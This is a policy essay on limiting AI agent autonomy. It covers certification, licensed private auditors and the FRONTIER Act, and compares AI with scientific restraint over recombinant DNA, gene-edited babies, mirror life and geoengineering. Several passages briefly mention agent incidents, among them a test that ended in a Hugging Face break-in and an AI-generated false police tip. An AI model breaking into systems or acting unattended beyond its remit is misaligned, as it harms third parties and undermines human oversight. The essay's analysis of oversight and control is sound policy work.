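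The effect of a standard depends on what would happen without it. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex won millions of users while certification was still new, so companies evidently do not need a certificate to find customers. The effect is probably larger in hospitals, banks and government offices, which are slower to buy uncertified software and where an agent's mistakes can be especially serious.

A standard could set a ceiling on autonomy. Feng and colleagues, who devised the five levels, suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and surroundings. A hospital's billing agent might be certified for L4 on condition that a person approves every refund, and lose the certificate if the hospital switched the approvals off. A buyer who insisted on certified products would then enforce a limited tool-only norm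 without any law.

Such a standard would need a list of consequential actions, and a proposal from AIUC would help to write one. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, AIUC recommends classifying AI incidents by the source of the failure, such as human oversight, and by the control that prevented or limited the loss. With enough of these records, a standards body could see which approvals prevent expensive accidents and which only cause delay.

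A certifier would also have to check that reviewers read what they approve. It could plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as airports test staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If a reviewer misses a share m of such requests, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)^n. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that m is below about 14 per cent. To show that m is below 1 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 in a row. A large company could run that many tests over a year, which would be impossible for a clinic with one part-time reviewer.

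Designing the ceiling is easier than finding someone who wants it, since business customers have little reason to pay for a delay that protects only strangers. Weil thinks UL stays reliable because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it could burn, whereas much of the danger from a rogue agent falls on people who never bought it.

The clearest proposal for a ceiling is the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress, which would let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford expect this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. Depending on how CAISI used the power, it might also cover other unattended work. But this would be a government standard with legal penalties, which private standards were supposed to make unnecessary.

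### Private regulators with public licences

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor approved by the government, so it sits between a purely private certifier and a government agency. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision.

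Both proposals try to keep rules from going out of date, a problem that also worries Buterin. Officials know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it, and a statute can take years to amend. A private verifier could change its tests as soon as a new kind of agent appeared. This argument is good for testing methods but less convincing for a tool-only norm, because whether a person should decide each consequential step is mostly a question about what risks society will accept, and verifiers have no special expertise in that.

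American states have tried to encourage private certification by offering developers a legal benefit. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut enacted a milder scheme that spring, a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

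Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the shield. For the invented firm described earlier, the tool is worth $7.8m a year more than the agent when the firm has to pay for all the harm it causes. A complete shield would cut the firm's expected damages to zero for both systems and put the agent $4m ahead again, minus the cost of certification. Unless the certifier required a tool, SB 813 would have removed most of the pressure strict liability puts on firms to avoid autonomy. Connecticut's scheme should remove less of it, depending on how much weight courts give the certificate.

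The most detailed plan is federal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. It would work like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses IVOs. Each applicant has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will assess developers and keep its methods current.
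2. Every "very large" developer hires a licensed IVO. This means a developer of frontier models with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of spending on AI development over the previous three years.
3. The IVO gets access to the developer's records, staff and systems. It reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least once every six months.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any weakness, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
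5. If the IVO finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

The assessments cover models that a developer uses only internally, so they would have applied to the OpenAI test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer would also have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

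Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in force. The July version would have overridden new state rules on AI developers' transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50's summary. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

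The July text covers some autonomous conduct. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, when a model does either with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". A single incident would have to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1bn in property damage. An IVO could therefore tell a developer to add approval steps. The Secretary's emergency orders can also apply to particular uses and depend on particular safeguards, so an order could stop unattended use of a model while still allowing chat.

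However, the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is lenient on agents because it does not compare them with safer alternatives. Suppose an agent brings society $15m a year in benefits and causes $10m in expected catastrophic harm, while a tool brings $11m in benefits and causes $0.1m in harm. The agent passes by $5m, although society would be $5.9m a year better off with the tool. An IVO that applied the test perfectly would have no duty to recommend the tool.

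### Who chooses the auditor?

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer hires its own IVO, so Weil's comparison with credit-rating agencies applies. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could choose whichever agency was most generous. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. On this view, competition among IVOs would lower their standards, although it is meant to improve their methods. Weil would therefore prefer insurers as verifiers.

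The comparison also reveals a weakness in Weil's explanation of UL's success. Investors in mortgage securities bore the losses themselves, just as toaster buyers bear the risk of burns, yet their demand for accuracy did not keep the rating agencies honest. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that financial regulations had made high ratings legally valuable, so investors wanted them even if they were inaccurate. If Partnoy is right, certification is most likely to become a formality where it brings a legal benefit, which SB 813 would have provided.

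Fathom, the nonprofit that backed SB 813, replies that under the FRONTIER Act all verifiers would answer to one public standard, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The July text partly supports these replies, because an IVO would lose its licence if it ceased to be independent of the industry, or if a developer it had assessed fell short and the IVO had failed either to find the problem or to recommend an adequate remedy.

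Whether the threat of revocation works depends on how often the government carries it out. Suppose an IVO has n clients of equal size. A client that it fails leaves with probability q. If it passes a client that it should have failed, the government revokes its licence with probability r, and it loses all n. The IVO can expect to lose fewer clients by being lenient whenever q is greater than r × n. If it has five clients and a 50% chance of losing one that it fails, the government would have to punish more than one in ten undeserved passes to deter leniency. Very few developers are large enough to need an IVO, so most IVOs would have only a few clients, and each would be a large share of their business. A single IVO serving the entire industry would have more reason to be strict, but it would have no competitors.

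Catching one bad pass in ten would take officials who can second-guess the verifiers' technical judgement. Weil points out that a government with such officials would have much less need for IVOs. The July text also makes IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious injury. A careless IVO therefore risks losing little beyond its licence. Jim Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

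There is good evidence that changing who hires auditors makes their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned at random to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

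The FRONTIER Act already provides for something like the repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. Congress could add the rest by letting the government assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers. An agent's safety is harder to measure than smoke, because two honest verifiers may disagree about it, but developers would at least no longer be able to choose the more lenient one.

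For now, developers are choosing their own auditors, with no licensing scheme. On 3 December 2026, the White House's AI task force and company leaders set the first deadlines under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls nonbinding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are to follow in January.

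Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups had told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments restrain companies only as much as the companies allow. They want mandatory, independent audits and government-set standards. The January control standards could still require a person to approve certain actions, but all six companies build AI models themselves, and any of them could legally ignore the requirement.

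## Which technologies have scientists restrained without a ban?

The six companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors can change their minds without breaking any law. Some scientists have kept similar voluntary promises, at least for a while. Biologists put off certain genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and later biologists have tried to prevent gene-edited babies and mirror-image bacteria. Climate researchers have run very few outdoor tests of ways to dim sunlight. Laws and funding rules were responsible for much of the restraint in some of these cases, even though people often cite them as proof that a profession can restrain itself.

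### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the genes into bacteria, but he stopped because he could not be sure that his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance.

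Berg and ten others published an appeal in *Science* in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a bacterial plasmid (a small ring of DNA)

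The signatories asked only that researchers think carefully before doing a third type of experiment, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Much of the field could therefore carry on. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and they wanted an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who complied could expect a decision within months. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger. But their warning was hard to dismiss because they included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the method and were giving up their own experiments.

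Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which lasted seven months. In February 1975 an international group met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and according to Campos the participants started on guidelines only after lawyers at the meeting had mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

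The NIH guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4), and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

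From then on, the NIH could enforce the norm by withdrawing funding, because it paid for the vast majority of this research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants. None of the legal controls proposed in Congress became law, according to the National Library of Medicine, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976. The next year it made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

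Scientists also gave up little by holding back. Few companies had invested in the technology when Berg and his colleagues called for the moratorium, so it mostly delayed research. Within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. Nobody knows whether scientists would have kept to the moratorium for ten years, or after biotechnology companies had products to sell.

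### Edited babies

In March 2015, Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 appeal, joined the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and fifteen others in a similar appeal in *Science*. CRISPR, a cheap new method, let researchers cut DNA at a place they chose, and some had begun to use it on human embryos. A change to an embryo's DNA passes to the child's descendants. The group strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to make babies, even where the law allowed it. Another group, writing in *Nature* the same month, wanted researchers to stop editing embryos altogether.

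In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until the method was safe and there was broad agreement in society. This gave scientists a clear limit, which they would cross only by placing an edited embryo in a womb.

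He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, crossed that line about two years later. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child followed. The twins' birth became public in November 2018 because a journalist found out, just before a second summit where He was due to speak. A few American scientists had known of his plans, and at least one had known about the pregnancy for months, but none of them told the public. He was apparently encouraged by a 2017 report in which the American academies accepted that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions.

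Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, but he was stopped by a Chinese court, which in December 2019 sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he had forged ethical approval. Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade what he had done but carried no clear penalty. In 2021 China made it a specific crime.

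By then many other countries had their own laws. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three co-authors looked at 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of these with exceptions, and no country expressly allowed it. In the United States, since late 2015, Congress has used a clause in the budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials, which would be illegal without the agency's approval.

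In 2025 several American start-ups, among them Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, said they wanted to develop embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30m from private investors and promised not to start a pregnancy until research showed that the technique was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. In May three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field, including its companies, had asked for a ten-year moratorium. The start-ups have not broken the norm yet, but they reject a ten-year pause and do not need grants from anyone who supports one. The American budget clause is a much bigger obstacle for them than their colleagues' disapproval.

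### Mirror life

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules, and nobody can build one yet. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, estimates that the first is 10 to 30 years away.

Public funders supported work on mirror bacteria at first. At a workshop in 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended mirror bacteria to the US National Science Foundation, which awarded $4m to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. According to Ornes, no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended the workshop. German, Chinese and European funders supported related work. At about the same time, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT funded by Open Philanthropy,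 began to study the risks. In February 2022 he described his worries over dinner to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists in the same hope, but none of them could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group of experts tried and failed to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten most life.

Thirty-eight scientists, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, published the result in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules and might not detect reversed ones. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control mirror bacteria either. A mirror bacterium could then spread as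 an invasive species and kill a large share of plants and animals, including people.

These scientists do not think containment would make mirror bacteria safe. A bacterium could be designed to depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but someone with a sample could fairly easily remove that dependence. They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be dangerous. They also recommend that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They propose no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research.

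Some of the scientists behind the paper wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar that February. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund research towards it, and a UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still reported no known group trying to make a mirror organism.

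The restraint on mirror life is the most complete of the four cases but also the least tested, because nobody has yet been in a position to build a mirror bacterium and had to decide against it. The researchers gave up a long-term goal and some grants, but little else, because the benefits look small. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few benefits beyond scientific curiosity and the manufacture of mirror molecules, which chemists could produce in other ways.

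Scientists disagree about whether to stop one step earlier, at mirror ribosomes, which are mirror-image versions of the cell machinery that assembles proteins. Adamala sees them as the natural place to stop because getting from there to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop them because they could make useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can, and he considers a living mirror organism far beyond present science. Other critics point out that immune systems already recognise some sugars, called glycans, that exist in both mirror-image forms. Zhu can follow a norm against making mirror organisms without giving up any of his research, but a norm against mirror ribosomes would end a promising line of work. If the norm against ribosomes fails, the norm against organisms will be much harder to keep.

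Governments have mostly given advice. The British research funder UKRI added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. American restrictions are under discussion, according to *Создание "зеркальных" организмов*, a Ukrainian news report. As recently as 17 November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) explained the basic idea to officials who might be new to it.

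The scientists behind the warning do not expect their norm to last on its own. Adamala and colleagues asked for laws in the original paper, and wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" because a determined attacker would ignore it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise sees voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step that could prepare the way for government action. Its Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which includes members from Chinese institutions, is still drafting its recommendations. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials tend to think self-regulation is enough until she takes them through scenarios in which the technology spreads or international tension rises.

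### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. For decades climate scientists hardly discussed it, partly because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. The taboo on research broke in 2006, when *Climatic Change* published an essay on geoengineering by the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

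Outdoor experiments in solar geoengineering remained rare, although most places had no law against them. British researchers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, but cancelled in 2012 after protests and a patent dispute. A Harvard team wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust at an altitude of 20 kilometres. Its first flight, planned for 2021 in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust. The Swedish Space Corporation withdrew after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Also in 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier.

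In each of these cases, opponents persuaded someone whose help the researchers needed, such as a launch company or a landlord. The researchers themselves had not decided that the experiment was wrong. Such pressure only works on people who ask for help. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two weather balloons in Mexico that carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide. His company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" for further releases. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed their own bans.

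How scientists describe an experiment also affects whether people object to it. In 2011 American scientists released smoke from a ship off California to see how it changed the clouds, and almost nobody complained, because they presented it as cloud research. Australian scientists have sprayed seawater over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020 to shade the coral. Both experiments resemble cloud brightening, one of the main proposals for solar geoengineering. In 2010 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to avoid geoengineering for the time being, except for small scientific studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

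The norm against geoengineering experiments has probably still slowed the technology. AI Impacts points out that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown they are safe, and nobody has shown this because experiments are lacking. Such a norm can sustain itself for a long time. It could also leave a government that turned to geoengineering in an emergency with very little idea what would happen.

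### Norms, laws or weak demand?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected a much longer list. She wanted to refute the idea that people inevitably build whatever is valuable, and named technologies that she thought concerns about safety or ethics had drastically slowed. She wasn't trying to show that norms can replace law. Sorted by what probably did most to hold each one back, her main examples look like this:

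| Grace's examples | Main restraint |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fracking, new recreational drugs | Law, though it varies greatly by country |
| Vaccine trials and other research on people | Law and official ethics committees |
| Genetically modified food | Law in some countries, and reluctant consumers |
| Cloning and genetic modification of people | Law in many countries, backed by a strong norm and limited demand |
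| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Treaties, and perhaps limited usefulness |
| Recombinant DNA | A norm, followed by a funding rule |
| Gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population | Scientists' caution, and a technology that is not yet ready |
| Geoengineering | A norm, and the lack of a paying customer |

In the first five rows, the restraint came mainly from law or treaty. Grace writes that the Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She also says countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, "without explicit coordination". There is no global treaty, but dozens of countries had separately passed laws, and Grace notes that the man who edited babies in China went to prison.

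Norms still matter where law is the main restraint. According to AI Impacts, Pfizer would have risked its standing in medicine, as well as a fine, if it had deliberately infected volunteers with Covid in defiance of the rules. A chief executive would find it similarly unthinkable to build a nuclear plant without following the safety standards. In both cases the norm is to obey the regulator, which gives the regulator much more power than its penalties alone would.

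Weak demand is harder to rule out. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could collect the value. A company that used geoengineering to cool the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. A large country might not need to, because even 5 per cent of the lowest estimate of the benefits would bring it $50bn a year, five times the highest estimate of the cost. But most of that benefit lies decades ahead, when the planet will be hotter, so governments have not yet had much reason to defy the norm. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials as the only cases AI Impacts has investigated. Human genetic engineering is still listed only as a plausible case.

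Grace also describes coordination that needs no authority. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and people avoid Victorian dress because others would find it odd. Mirror life has so far been like eating sand, in that the biologists didn't want to make it once they believed it might kill them. Restraint required only spreading that belief. Embryo editing is different because some parents and investors want it, however many scientists disapprove.

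### When does a norm hold?

| | Recombinant DNA | Edited babies | Mirror life | Outdoor geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A limited number of laboratories | Potentially any well-equipped fertility clinic | Nobody yet | Small tests: almost anyone. Large-scale cooling: a government |
| Commercial reward | Small in 1974 | Potentially large | Small | Huge for the world, uncertain for a seller |
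| Would others notice a violation? | Usually, on publication | Not until somebody talks | Perhaps not | Only if it is large or announced |
| Dependence on common funders or journals | Strong | Weak | Strong so far | Weak |
| Clear line | Yes | Yes | For organisms, but not for ribosomes | No |
| Result | Held for seven months, then became a funding rule | Broken within three years | Held for two years | Broken repeatedly on a small scale |

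Four cases are too few to tell how much each condition contributes, but they do show that a clear line is not enough. The line around edited babies was the clearest of the four, and He Jiankui still crossed it. Its clarity did help afterwards, because nobody could dispute that he had broken the norm, whereas people still argue about whether spraying seawater over a reef counts as geoengineering.

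The number of people who could break the norm seems to matter more. Suppose that each of *n* laboratories has a chance *p* of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so for *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With ten laboratories and a 1 per cent chance each, the norm has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With 1,000 laboratories it has practically no chance, and each would have to be a hundred times less likely to break the norm to bring the figure back to 37 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be whoever most underestimates the danger.

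Shared funders can keep *p* low, as the NIH did, because they see a proposal before the work starts, while journals see the work only afterwards. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Germany would not learn from them. Time's *Doomsday* treats this as the only precedent for the appeal of 1974. It failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American journals later held back papers and, as Grace describes, recorded who had discovered what so that scientists could claim credit after the war, which removed most of the reward for defecting. Journals can't offer the same incentive to a company that wants customers more than citations, and scientists can also announce results without a journal, as He Jiankui did when he announced the birth of gene-edited twins on YouTube.

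The most important condition for voluntary restraint may be that the people who would do the work agree with it. Berg, Boyer, Cohen and Adamala were all giving up their own experiments. The Harvard team, by contrast, still believed in its balloon experiment when it gave up, and the embryo-editing start-ups believe in their product. A norm can restrain people who share its premise, but opponents have needed a launch company, a budget clause or a court to stop those who don't.

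Scientists restrained recombinant DNA research without a ban only during the seven-month moratorium. After that, researchers who relied on NIH funding faced rules with penalties, as did all researchers in Cambridge. Gene-edited babies were never a good example of restraint without a ban, because many countries had outlawed them before He Jiankui began his work. Outdoor geoengineering is a good example in most of the world, but some people are breaking the norm, and governments have begun to respond with bans. Mirror life is the only case in which scientists have so far achieved complete restraint with hardly any law behind them. They did so at least a decade before anyone could build a mirror organism, when little money was at stake, and they are asking governments for a ban while those conditions last.

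## Could AI developers restrain themselves?

Biologists gave up mirror bacteria before anyone knew how to make them, but AI developers would have to give up agents that tens of millions of people already use. Few of the conditions that helped the biologists apply to AI developers.

Restraint is easier because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. But even if only six developers had to comply, and each had a 5 per cent chance a year of breaking a tool-only norm, independently of the others, the norm would have about a 21 per cent chance of lasting five years. The real odds are probably worse, because the first developer to break it would tempt the rest. Thousands of other firms can write the software that lets a model run unattended, so developers would have to restrict their customers as well as themselves. Some developers would also never join.

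AI developers have much more to gain from breaking the norm than geneticists did in 1974, because customers pay to hand over whole tasks. The line is also less clear than the one against creating gene-edited babies, because one product can span several levels of autonomy.

Rivals would notice at once if a company advertised an unattended mode, but they might never learn that it used unattended agents in its own research. The company itself may not know what its agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, took two months to detect and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

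No funder has as much power over AI companies as the NIH had over geneticists. The closest equivalents are Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes them. But both earn more when AI agents are used more. Skilled researchers also have leverage because they are scarce, and they might have reasons to ask for restraint. But they are divided about agents and use them more than almost anyone, whereas Berg and Adamala believed in the dangers they warned about.

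### What do codes of ethics require?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing professionals, last rewrote its code of ethics in 2018. The code protects people's autonomy but does not limit the autonomy of machines. Under its most relevant rule, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must reassess it frequently while it is in use, "or it should not be deployed". This rule covers many AI agents, but a company can comply by testing them often. The code also requires members to report signs of danger and to consider going public if their managers do nothing. The engineering society IEEE requires its members to put public safety first.

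The societies can do little more than expel a member who ignores their codes, and a programmer does not need to be a member to get a job. A civil engineer who loses a state licence, by contrast, can no longer sign off a bridge. American licensing boards offered an exam for software engineers from 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

Codes of ethics may not influence even people who have just been reminded of them. In 2018 researchers at North Carolina State University gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants told to consider the ACM code made much the same decisions as the others. A rule against unattended agents would at least be more specific than most of the code, but someone would have to enforce it.

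### What have employees achieved?

Employees have more power than their professional societies because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023 when they threatened to leave and got Sam Altman reinstated, although they used that power to overrule the board.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees later urged both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits. Anthropic had refused to let its AI be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance,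 and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms it had rejected.

A broader appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It launched with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then move too fast for anyone to control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

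The letter's signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, and signing commits them to nothing. The biologists who signed the 1974 appeal stopped their own experiments, but most of the people who signed this letter have presumably kept developing new models. Their stated reason is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

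A tool-only norm would support part of what the open letter's signatories want, since automated AI research is done largely by agents working unattended. But they are worried about the pace of research, which a company could slow while still selling office agents to everyone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes a statement in which OpenAI backs the letter and expects that the world may have to pace AI "at some point in the future".

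A single resignation may have had a quicker effect. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

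The timing does not prove that Coxon caused this. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points out that people had been raising similar alarms for years without much notice. He thinks this one spread because the Hugging Face break-in and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had already made the public uneasy. A resignation in a quieter month would probably get much less of a response.

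### Should worried employees leave?

Coxon's actions roughly match the advice to employees under SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition given by Alexander, who coined the term. Under that definition, companies and countries that take the danger seriously must also stop, whether or not they expect others to continue, and employees should quit even if they work on safety or think their company is better than its competitors.

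Alexander would prefer a global pause, his Plan A, but he thinks it will probably fail. He therefore argues for preserving Plan C, in which careful companies race for a lead. He argues that if careful researchers leave and careful companies stop, less careful ones will build the most dangerous systems. EconoTimes describes his alternative as keeping safety-focused researchers inside the leading laboratories. Buterin objects that several laboratories following Plan C would race one another.

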